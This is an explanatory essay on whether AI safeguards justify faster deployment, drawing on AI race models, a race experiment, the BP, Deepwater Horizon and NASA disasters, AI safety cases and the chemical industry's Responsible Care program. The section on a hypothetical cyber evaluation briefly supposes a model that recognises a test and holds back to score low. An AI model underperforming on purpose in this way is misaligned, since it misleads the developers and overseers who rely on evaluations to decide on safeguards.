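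AI developers may not be able to expect a rescue. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government guarantee could help pay for data centers, but she soon withdrew the remark. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout because other developers would replace any that failed. Both were discussing debts, not accidents. A rescue after an accident might keep the models running but give the owners little. When the American government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took almost 80% of the company, so shareholders had good reason to wish AIG had never needed rescuing. Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) observe that complete insurance removes any incentive to prevent an accident, but a rescue like AIG's is far from complete insurance.

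A product manager may bear much less of the loss from an accident than her company does. Her bonus may depend on launching a feature on time, while an accident could happen two years later, when she has another job. If the safety team also pays for the clean-up, its work protects the company, but for her it is also insurance, as in the last row of the table. With the safeguard, the chance of an accident is 1%, which is half the 2% she would otherwise accept but twice what it would be if she bore the whole loss.

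## If safeguards work, is it wrong to go faster?

A car whose brakes grip twice as hard can travel about 40% faster and still stop in the same distance, ignoring the driver's reaction time. A town whose cars improved this much might sensibly raise its speed limit, because people would get home sooner at no extra risk of hitting something. Similarly, a developer with better safeguards has a good reason to launch more, because refusing would hold back products that people want.

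The comparison also suggests what could go wrong. A car going 40% faster has about twice the kinetic energy, so any crash the brakes fail to prevent will be worse. The brakes may not be as good as the town believes. Pedestrians also share the danger without benefiting from the faster travel.

### How much faster?

Suppose the invented developer launches 20 features a year and each causes five incidents on average, for a total of 100. If a safeguard cuts incidents per launch by a fraction r, and the number of launches grows by a factor of k, the new total is 100(1 − r)k. The total stays at 100 when k = 1/(1 − r). A safeguard that prevents half the incidents (r = 0.5) therefore lets the developer double its launches without causing more incidents, and one that prevents 90% lets it launch ten times as many features.

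| Launches multiplied by | Safeguard stops 90% | Stops 80% | Stops 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 incidents | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 250 |
| 10 | 100 | 200 | 500 |

If a developer believes its safeguard stops 90% of incidents and launches ten times as much, but the safeguard really stops 80%, it will cause twice as many incidents as before. Small errors matter most for the best safeguards. If a developer doubles its launches because it believes a safeguard stops 50% of incidents, and the true figure is 45%, incidents rise by 10%. If it launches ten times as much because it believes a safeguard stops 90%, and the true figure is 85%, incidents rise by 50%.

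Such errors are hard to detect. Suppose the developer tries the safeguard on enough launches that 20 incidents would have happened without it. A 90% safeguard would let through about two incidents and an 80% safeguard about four. But if incidents happen independently, the 80% safeguard would let through two or fewer about a quarter of the time.

A safeguard also seldom covers every kind of incident. Suppose 60 of the 100 incidents are of a kind that the safeguard prevents 90% of the time, and the other 40 are privacy leaks it doesn't affect. With the safeguard, 46 incidents remain, so the developer can launch only about 2.2 times as much before the total returns to 100. If the developer also shortens its privacy reviews and leaks rise by half, that limit falls to about 1.5 times.

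These calculations all assume that harm rises in proportion to exposure. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) makes the same assumption about everyday errors, such as bad advice from a travel agency's chatbot. The assumption is less likely to hold for AI agents that work together, or for an attack that works on every copy of a model once someone discovers it.

Going past the break-even point isn't always wrong, since extra launches bring benefits too. Safer aircraft may have encouraged airlines to fly larger planes, which kill more people when they crash, but most people think cheap air travel is worth it.

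### The climber who is sure to fall

The aircraft example comes from Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, who argue that the case of AI is different. They think that a safeguard could do harm even if it works as intended and nobody becomes careless. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Without it she will soon fall and break a few bones, and with it she will climb higher and may die. They conclude that it would be wrong to give her the chalk. The argument about AI has four premises:

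1. AI will have a safety failure at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached by then.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

They use "failure" to mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They present the argument as a puzzle, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

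A numerical example shows how the argument could succeed. Suppose a developer releases a more powerful model each year for ten years, and the first failure ends AI development for good. A failure in the first year would do 1 unit of harm, and the harm doubles each year, reaching 512 units in the tenth. If each model has a 50% chance of failing, the expected harm is 5 units. If a safeguard cuts that chance to 10%, the expected harm rises to about 45 units, because development is more likely to reach the later years, when a failure does far more harm. In this example, the safeguard reduces expected harm if development stops after five years or fewer, and increases it if development lasts longer.

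The first premise is not quite true here, because the safeguarded developer has a 35% chance of getting through all ten years without failing. Failure would also be uncertain over an unlimited period if safety improved quickly enough. If the yearly chance of failure started at 10% and halved every year, the chance of ever failing would stay below 20%. Cappelen and colleagues call people who expect something like this optimists, and give three reasons to doubt them. Safety depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits its reliability. Near-perfect safety gets harder to achieve as one approaches it, whereas causing damage takes no precision. And even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the balance will fluctuate, and a brief lapse could be disastrous. These are good reasons to think that safety won't keep up with AI that grows more powerful forever, but they don't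 show that developers have to keep going. Cappelen and colleagues leave to further work whether people might choose not to build such systems.

The second premise is weaker if people can limit the damage. If they could keep the harm from any failure in the example to 4 units, expected harm would be about 2 units with or without the safeguard. Cappelen and colleagues reply that undoing damage is often harder than preventing it, and that death can't be undone. They accept that some measures can both prevent a fall and soften one, like handles fixed to the rock, which the climber can grab on the way down. The AI equivalent might be a system that lets staff shut down a misbehaving agent quickly.

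The third premise may be true, but it concerns only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, when only the village can be saved. Saving it means the first successful attack destroys a town instead of a village, but it is obviously right. They answer that nobody can be as certain of a later AI catastrophe as this story requires, and that if safety measures make one failure worse, they make every failure worse.

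But a climber who falls has to start again from the ground. An AI accident wouldn't erase the methods and chips that developers had accumulated, so they could resume close to where they left off. If development in the numerical example continued after every failure, the safeguard would cut expected harm over the ten years from about 512 units to 102. The argument therefore works only if an early disaster would stop development or slow it a great deal, which could happen but is a lot to assume.

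The fourth premise is hard to reject, but somebody could give the climber chalk and also make her stop at ten feet, instead of just giving it or refusing it. A safety framework that halted development at a threshold would do the same, if the company kept to it.

Cappelen and colleagues also mention that if AI seems safe, it will attract more money, which could make it powerful sooner. This argument is closer to the worry about exposure, and it doesn't assume that failure is certain. But it needs a reason to think developers would spend the money on speed.

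### What rivals add

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the best-known model of an AI race in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes and extends it. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the chance of avoiding a disaster, which would leave every team with nothing. Enmity, e, measures how much teams mind losing. If e = 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

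When teams know each other's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose without being overtaken. Suppose it leads by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up could catch up by choosing safety s − Δ, and winning would then be worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore holds back only if s is at most Δ/e. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

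If μ and e are both 1, the average risk is 1 − 1/(n + 1) for n teams, or 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If full safety required giving up half as much speed relative to capability (μ = 2), the risk with two teams would fall to 42%. The leader would still give up as much speed as its lead allows, until it is fully safe, but would get twice as much safety for it. The model has one race with a fixed finish, so it can't show whether safer teams would go further. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that teams that know more about their position in the race can face a higher risk.

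*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises at a steady speed g. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could happen at any time. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability grows and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability grows.

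The result depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur above the threshold. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing its plan alone), but keeping pace with the threshold is. Between these values, both are equilibria. The firms may prefer the safe pace, but a firm that slows down alone loses its lead to a rival that keeps racing.

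This is one way a working safeguard could make things worse. Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is a constant 1.1. The firms can then keep to the safe pace and face no risk. If a safeguard cuts the hazard by 60%, to 0.44, racing becomes worthwhile, and the chance of disaster in the time a firm takes to gain one unit of capability is about 36%.

Faster safety research has the opposite effect. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so the firms can sustain a safe pace even at a hazard of 0.44, and that pace is nearly twice as fast as before. The model therefore supports the argument from better brakes when safety research raises the level of capability firms can safely reach, but not when a safeguard only makes it less dangerous to exceed that level. Real safeguards probably do some of both.

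It also matters whether firms can see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh show that a safe pace is harder to sustain if a firm can build up a lead in secret before it deploys a model. In an earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), they found that firms may all want to stop together while none wants to stop first, and that if each is slow to notice when the others have stopped, they may never stop. They give the example of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Asked in January 2026 if he would support a pause that all his rivals joined, he said, "I think so."

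Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that compete for a commercial prize, each counting only its share of the risk that its speed creates. The labs complete a critical period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to 4.1%. If every lab instead had to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance would still be 53.6%. The starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls them illustrative, so the comparison between policies is more useful than the percentages.

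*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a certain market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. According to the University of Chicago Harris School, where Bueno de Mesquita works, the paper's model also implies that each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed when more firms enter.

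Competition doesn't always work this way. In Tsoy's model, companies build products on another company's AI model and lose money when it misbehaves. Competition generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits, though the AI model's supplier may invest too little. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that some may hold back too long, hoping to learn from their rivals' experiments.

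### People in a simulated race

These models assume that firms calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money.

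Winners who had developed unsafely could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Even with the 90% maximum, the incentive to develop unsafely was strong. In a nine-round race against a rival who always played safe, a player who also always played safe would split the prize and earn 59 units. A player who chose unsafe development in one round would win the whole prize and face only a 10% chance of a setback, for expected earnings of about 99 units.

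Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who were generally more willing to gamble would make more unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. After a rival chose unsafe development, the odds that a player would choose it in the next round were nearly twice as high.

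The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048). In a version that ignored players' first-round choices, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen unsafe development and the rival had not, the pattern seems to have reversed, with players who were ahead making more unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned these analyses in advance, so a new experiment would need to confirm the results.

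The group with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later, most resembles a company with a good safeguard. One caption in the paper says that this group played more safely than the others, but the regressions and the discussion suggest the reverse. If the regressions and discussion are right, people chose unsafe development somewhat more often when the maximum risk was lower, but they still ended up safer. Cutting the maximum from 60% to 10% divides the chance of a setback by six, and players with the higher maximum already chose unsafe development so often that nobody could choose it six times as often. A company can multiply its launches by six, so it has much more room to cancel out a safeguard than these players did.

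### When going faster is justified

A developer has a good case for speeding up if it has measured how well its safeguards work against all the harms its launches cause, including those that shorter reviews would let through, and stays well below the break-even point. It should count severity as well as the number of launches. If going faster means releasing models whose failures do twice as much harm, the break-even point for a safeguard that stops 90% of incidents falls from ten times as many launches to five. For a failure that nobody could recover from, even a small error in these estimates could be too much to risk.

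Going faster can be a mistake even when a developer weighs its own risks and benefits correctly. In a race, each company may be right to match its rival's speed, although both would be better off if neither sped up. A safeguard is then a poor justification for going faster, because the company would probably have sped up anyway. The remedy is an agreement in which each company can check that the others are complying.

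Going faster can also increase harm to third parties while total harm falls. Suppose that 70 of a developer's 100 incidents hurt its users and 30 hurt third parties, such as people whom scammers target with the product. A new safeguard prevents 90% of the incidents that hurt users but only 20% of those that hurt third parties. If the developer triples its launches, incidents that hurt users fall to 21, while those that hurt third parties rise to 72. The total falls to 93, so the developer could truthfully say that its products cause less harm than before.

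The users at least get three times as many features, while the strangers suffer more than twice as much harm. As with the uninsured losses in the care model, the developer may pay for little of that harm. To avoid making the strangers worse off, the developer would have to calculate their break-even point separately, which here allows only a quarter more launches.

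## Can a good safety record hide danger?

To work out how much faster it can safely go, a developer needs a fair idea of its current risk. Companies often judge that risk from their record, such as how many accidents they have had and which tests they have passed. But a record of common accidents is very weak evidence about rare ones. Before their worst disasters, managers at BP and NASA treated good records as evidence about dangers those records didn't measure. The official inquiries support that conclusion well, but offer much less support for the idea that safety work itself made anyone careless.

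### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured another 180. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's official account, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), staff were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for gasoline. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. Shortly before the explosion the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control screen showed 7.9 feet. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and an idling truck probably ignited the vapor. All 15 people who died were contractors in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the stack.

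Safety engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns falls, vehicle accidents and other events that usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment so they don't leak, burn or explode. A refinery has enough minor injuries to count every year, but may go decades without a major explosion. Suppose the yearly chance of a major explosion doubles from 1 in 30 to 1 in 15 because the pipes are wearing out. The number of falls stays the same, and the refinery still has a 71% chance of going five years without a major explosion, down from 84%.

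BP's executives mostly monitored personal injuries. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told the head of BP's refining and marketing business that the site had its "best ever" injury rate. They offered him no plan for process safety, which was getting worse. Leaks and spills rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, and the refinery ranked 79th out of 82 in the country for the share of time its equipment was fit to run. Staff were also finishing fewer process safety tasks on time. The manager in charge attributed this to BP's decision to drop that measure from the bonus formula. BP raised the site's bonuses even though three workers died in accidents there in 2004.

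BP's vice president for health and safety in refining told investigators that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City, but didn't because injury rates had improved. This is the clearest evidence that the injury rate affected a decision. Refining executives also ordered a 25% spending cut for 2005, and the refinery's leader persuaded them to restore less than half of it. Six days before the explosion, he told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". The federal workplace safety regulator made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

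The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended a second inquiry, which BP set up under former Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that BP had mistaken better injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, which gave it "a false sense of confidence". But the panel's charter barred it from investigating the explosion's root causes or assigning blame, and it could not tell whether BP had ever withheld money from safety to save costs. The Chemical Safety Board, which did investigate causes, blamed poor oversight by BP's leaders, their failure to concentrate on major hazards, and a culture that discouraged people from reporting bad news. It also found that years of cost-cutting by BP and Amoco, the previous owner, had left the refinery vulnerable to catastrophe.

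Maintenance spending fell 41% between 1992 and 1999, so a good injury rate in 2004 can't explain the poor state of the equipment. It might explain why executives did nothing about it, but they had other information too. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported exceptional fear of a catastrophe at the site, and workers told them that managers were "too worried about seat belts". Visiting executives saw the main findings in February. The site's business plan, dated eight days before the explosion, included a warning that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. The executives may have sincerely trusted the injury rate over all this. Or they may have used it as a convenient reason not to spend money, and after 15 deaths found it easier to admit to trusting a misleading statistic.

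BP responded to warnings largely with more work on personal safety. In 2004 its internal auditors reported that many business units didn't understand their major hazards. Executives then told managers to concentrate on vehicle safety and the company's "Golden Rules", which mostly covered activities such as lifting loads and working at heights. The Texas City refinery added stricter punishments for breaking rules. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel thought that well-meant initiatives from head office had overloaded refinery staff and may have undermined process safety. This is the closest BP's history comes to an example of visible safety work reducing scrutiny elsewhere, but neither inquiry measured how much attention staff diverted.

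### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, gas burst from a well that BP owned in the Gulf of Mexico and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Earlier that day, a ceremony aboard had celebrated seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, suggest that past good results made the crew expect good results to continue. But a record of few injuries is no evidence that the cement at the bottom of a well is holding back oil and gas.

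The crew tested the cement separately by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe to zero and watching whether it stayed there. Rising pressure would mean that fluid was getting past the cement. The pressure rose repeatedly, and the crew decided that fluid in the surrounding pipe must be squeezing the drill pipe, which they called a "bladder effect". They then ran the test on a smaller pipe, where the pressure stayed low, and accepted this as a pass although the drill pipe was still at high pressure. BP also had a team that could check the cement by another method, but had sent it back to shore after consulting a standard decision tree.

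The national commission that investigated the disaster blamed management failures at BP, Transocean, which operated the rig, and Halliburton, which supplied the cement. It found that many of the decisions that made a blowout more likely had also saved time and money, whether or not that was the purpose. It criticized the crew for not running the test as though the well might be unsound, but it did not claim that the injury record led them to misread the gauges. A crew with a worse record might have made the same mistake, and the cost of delay could explain it just as well.

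### NASA before Challenger and Columbia

NASA's managers relied on a different kind of record, the safe return of earlier shuttle flights. Hot gas had repeatedly damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, but no shuttle had been lost. Those safe returns were poor evidence that a cold launch would be safe, because all four of the coldest flights had damaged O-rings, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones. The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting for a warmer day. The company's managers withdrew the advice after NASA officials objected, and seven astronauts died.

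NASA had safety staff, but nobody invited them to that discussion. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the disaster, called this a "silent" safety program. Budget cuts had left the safety offices understaffed, and some of them reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check. The commission identified a failed booster joint as the physical cause and a flawed decision to launch as a contributing cause. It criticized the safety offices for failing to restrain anyone. The offices may also have reassured people who assumed safety staff were involved, as a bank's chief risk officer might, but the commission didn't claim that.

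NASA then flew 87 missions without losing a shuttle. This was weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because even with a 1-in-50 chance of disaster on every flight, there would be about a one-in-six chance of such a record. During these years, pieces of insulating foam kept breaking off the fuel tank, which the original design did not allow. In February 2003 Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth because foam had damaged its left wing during launch.

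Foam had come off the same part of the tank on at least four earlier flights. In *Warning, or False Alarm* (2015), Sandman, a risk communication consultant, argues that safety professionals tend to see a near miss as a warning, while most other people see it as evidence that the risk is low. NASA's managers took the second view. According to Rae and Alexander, a report written before the flight preceding Columbia's last put the chance of no foam coming off that area at 99%. A later review estimated a 10% chance of losing foam there, ten times the risk NASA had assumed.

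NASA made three kinds of error in arriving at the 99% figure, and an invented example shows their combined effect. Suppose engineers have clear pictures of 50 out of 100 flights, and five of those flights lost foam from a ramp on the left of the tank. The true rate of loss is about 10%. If the engineers count every flight without pictures as a flight without a loss, their estimate falls to 5%. If they average in a similar ramp on the right, which never loses foam, it falls to 2.5%. If they also overlook three of the five losses, it falls to 1%.

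During Columbia's last mission, engineers used a computer model to estimate the damage from the foam. It predicted dangerous damage, but they thought the model was too pessimistic and judged the damage acceptable. They weren't confident in this judgment and asked for photographs of the wing, but that request never got through. By the time their analysis reached mission managers, most of the doubt had disappeared from it. The managers, who had already said the foam was not a safety issue, took the analysis as confirmation and went ahead with a normal landing.

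The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organization, unlike the one before Challenger. Instead, it concluded that management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam, in a passage quoted in the Center for Public Integrity's *NASA's Failure to Ensure Safety in Human Space Flight*. Its chairman, Hal Gehman, blamed the loss of NASA's "system of checks and balances", the journalist Warwick reported. The Board's summary, published by Spaceflight Now, listed reliance on past success among the organizational causes, but also schedule pressure.

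Rae and Alexander also note the Board's finding that renewed faith in procedures had undone any cultural improvement after Challenger. The post-Challenger reforms thus became a reason for confidence before Columbia. This is better evidence of a reassurance effect than anything in the Rogers Commission's findings. But a NASA follow-up emphasized that the agency's safety and engineering organizations lacked authority and independence. If that was the main problem, NASA needed stronger safety offices, and the two disasters can't show whether those offices would have made managers relax even more.

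### Tests that can't bring bad news

Rae and Alexander call a safety activity probatively blind if it makes people much more confident than its ability to reveal problems justifies. They distinguish work that makes a system safer, such as adding a second valve, from work that assesses how safe it is and work that assures other people of its safety. Most tests and reviews both assess and assure. The danger is that staff come to expect only assurance, and even schedule work on the assumption that a test will find nothing.

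An activity is probatively blind if it took place and people expected it to provide information, but it didn't change decision-makers' beliefs. This excludes cases where nobody ran a test. It also excludes cases where decision-makers understood the danger and chose not to act, which may be what happened at Texas City. The system doesn't have to be unsafe, since a test of a sound battery can also be uninformative.

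Sometimes a test can't detect the problem. Before two batteries failed on Boeing 787s in 2013, the battery manufacturer had scanned every battery for defects, but at too low a resolution to show them. It had also concluded that a short circuit wouldn't spread, based on one documented test in which it drove a nail into a single cell. Thales used these results in its safety analysis, Boeing reviewed that analysis, and the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's work, so all three relied on the same inadequate tests. The estimated chance of a battery venting smoke was less than one in ten billion flight hours, but both failures occurred within the first 52,000 flight hours.

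In other cases the test works but people explain away the result, as the crew did on Deepwater Horizon, or a warning disappears as staff summarize it for their superiors. Rae and Alexander's most extreme example is an Australian government program to insulate homes, in which four installers died. Officials had been concerned about training and workplace safety, but after a series of risk workshops these topics were missing from the project's list of risks. The workshops seem to have left the team less aware of the danger than before.

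### Reading history backwards

These accounts all begin with a disaster, which makes it easy to find warnings that nobody could have picked out at the time. Many organizations with the same offices and habits never had a disaster. Suppose 80% of refineries judge their explosion risk by their injury rate. Even if the habit did no harm, investigators would find it at about 80% of the refineries that exploded. Rae and Alexander accept much of this. They say the mechanisms they describe are visible only in hindsight, that they chose their four cases for their detailed records, and that their causal claims are cautious hypotheses.

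Documents from before the accident are useful evidence because hindsight can't have influenced the consultants' survey at Texas City or the business plan that predicted a death. But the Chemical Safety Board examined more than 30,000 documents, and a refinery that never exploded may have equally alarming papers that nobody has had a reason to read.

The best check against hindsight is to look at sites that had no such disaster, as the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel partly did. It examined all five of BP's American refineries and found that every one tolerated serious departures from safe practice and appeared complacent about major risks. So investigators did not see these weaknesses only because Texas City had exploded. But the other four refineries shared them without a comparable explosion, so they are a poor guide to where a disaster will happen. The evidence is also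 limited because all five refineries belonged to one company and the panel's job was to find things to improve.

Texas City reported its best injury rate while its leaks and spills were rising, and this one case is enough to show that the two measures can move in opposite directions. The inquiries provide weaker evidence that good injury records cause managers to neglect other dangers. That claim rests largely on what executives said afterwards, and testing it properly would require comparing many sites, including safe ones.

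### A completed checklist

An AI developer can find out whether its tests miss dangers before a disaster happens. Suppose a developer wants to know if its next model could help criminals break into computer networks. It gives the model 50 hacking tasks and decides that the model will need extra safeguards if it solves at least ten. The model solves four. An employee ticks "cyber evaluation complete" on the release checklist, and executives approve the launch without the extra safeguards.

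The score would often form part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. British nuclear regulators introduced the method in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to it in their safety frameworks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases for advanced AI tend to treat a system as safe because its developer couldn't find problems just before release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that tests are only part of the case for it. They also criticize a published template that gives evidence for the claim of no risk of a novel cyberattack but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

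The invented developer hasn't explained why a dangerous model would have solved more than four tasks. A dangerous model might have scored just as low if the testers gave it poor tools or too few attempts, or if it recognized the test and held back. The developer could check by running the same evaluation on ten models it knows to be dangerous, perhaps because it trained them to be. Suppose it initially thinks the new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If the evaluation catches nine of the ten, a low score reduces that chance to about 2%. If it catches only one, the chance is still about 18%, and the tick on the checklist is almost no evidence of safety. Battery inspectors could have discovered the problem with their scanner by scanning a battery with a known defect.

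Even a good score covers only the model. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that benchmark results (scores on standard sets of test questions) are necessary but can't establish safety, because accidents often come from interactions between parts of a system. They cite Boeing, which argued that a subsystem's success on a military tanker was enough evidence to use it on the 737 MAX. The subsystem worked differently there and contributed to fatal crashes. The developer's email tool connects the model to a user's inbox and lets it send messages. A product manager who sees the tick and shortens the tool's security review is using the score as evidence about a risk that nobody tested, much as BP's executives used the injury rate.

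More paperwork won't necessarily help. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cover a system from its earliest design until its retirement, which would catch problems that a last-minute test can't. They also warn against "paper safety", in which a document only rubber-stamps a decision, though they accept that AI researchers don't intend this and often test rigorously. But even a thorough document can miss a danger. The Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well in an emergency, failed in a way that its safety analysis had not covered, even though the risk assessment of its control system alone was 472 pages long.

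How staff react to a bad result is more informative than the length of the document. If the model had solved 15 tasks, they might have suspected a fault in the test and run it again, as the crew on Deepwater Horizon did. If they rerun the test only after high scores, the model will eventually pass by chance. A model that belongs above the threshold but scores below it by luck 20% of the time has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The developer can prevent this by deciding before the first attempt what score would delay the launch and what would justify a second attempt.

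## Do voluntary industry safety programs let members do less?

A voluntary program is a set of safety or environmental commitments that companies join without legal compulsion. Membership is visible safety work, so it could loosen scrutiny in the same ways as a company's own safety team, and it also lets members rely on each other's efforts. Economists have studied this most closely in the American chemical industry, where one program seems to have been followed by more pollution but fewer accidents among its members, though neither result is firmly established. AI developers have joined several programs since 2023 and have often fallen short of what they promised, but nobody has shown that joining made them less careful.

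### Why companies join

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies also lost stock market value, according to *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003). The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that in the industry's own polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

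Companies that share a reputation each have a reason to let the others protect it. Suppose one company can spend $10 million on cleaner plants and earn the industry $100 million in goodwill, shared in proportion to sales. A company with 5% of sales would gain only $5 million, so it leaves the spending to others. A company with 20% would gain $20 million, so it would pay even if nobody else did. This may be why large companies that concentrated on chemicals, such as Dow and DuPont, led the chemical industry's program.

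Companies also join to keep the government from regulating them. Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that the codes emerged in industries that the public considered untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Members were therefore often already in trouble before the program could affect them.

A program can fail because the wrong companies join. A company with dirty plants has the most to gain from membership, since after an accident it can say it was following accepted industry practice. Economists call this adverse selection. A program can also fail because members free-ride, enjoying the shared reputation without doing the work to earn it. King and Lenox describe membership as a form of insurance, which makes free-riding a kind of moral hazard.

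Only free-riding could make a company less careful than it would have been outside the program. Adverse selection makes members look worse than nonmembers even if joining doesn't change how any company behaves.

### Dirtier companies joined

The chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members to take part. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not specify the results companies had to achieve. One code required members to keep reducing waste but set no amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, with no outside check required. One of the association's directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but by 2000 it had never expelled one for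 breaking the codes.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. American plants must report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit in its part of the industry that year:

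expected emissions = α + β₁ · size + β₂ · size²

A plant's relative emissions were its actual emissions minus this figure, measured in standard deviations.

Companies with high relative emissions joined more often. About 9% of companies were members in 1990. For a company with that average chance of being a member, having plants one standard deviation dirtier than expected would raise the chance to roughly 13%. Large companies, companies in dirtier parts of the industry and companies with well-known names (which King and Lenox measured by asking business students) were also more likely to join. Members may appear dirtier partly because they report their emissions more accurately.

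Lenox summarizes a later study, Lenox and Nash (2003), of four trade association programs and more than 4,000 companies in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. In at least one program the more polluting companies tended to join, while in another the cleaner ones did. The programs that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members who broke the rules. Four programs are too few to show that expulsion kept polluters away, but it is a sensible explanation, because a polluter has less to gain from joining a program that might publicly expel it.

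### Did members then pollute more?

King and Lenox also measured how quickly companies improved. In their simplest comparison, members' relative emissions improved by 0.045 standard deviations a year less than non-members', a statistically significant difference. When they compared each company with itself over time, the gap was 0.070 but not statistically significant. That method can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 to 160 companies between 1990 and 1996.

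In a third comparison, King and Lenox looked at the years before the program began. From 1990, non-members' emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster than they had before, while members' fell about 2 points faster. The difference remained significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. If members' reductions would have sped up as much as non-members' without Responsible Care, the program slowed them by about 9 points a year.

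But King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn the attention of activists and regulators to companies that hadn't joined. If so, the program made those companies more careful while members went on much as before, so non-members aren't a fair comparison. Members may also have made the easiest cuts before 1990. Over the whole period, the industry's danger-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the fall mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

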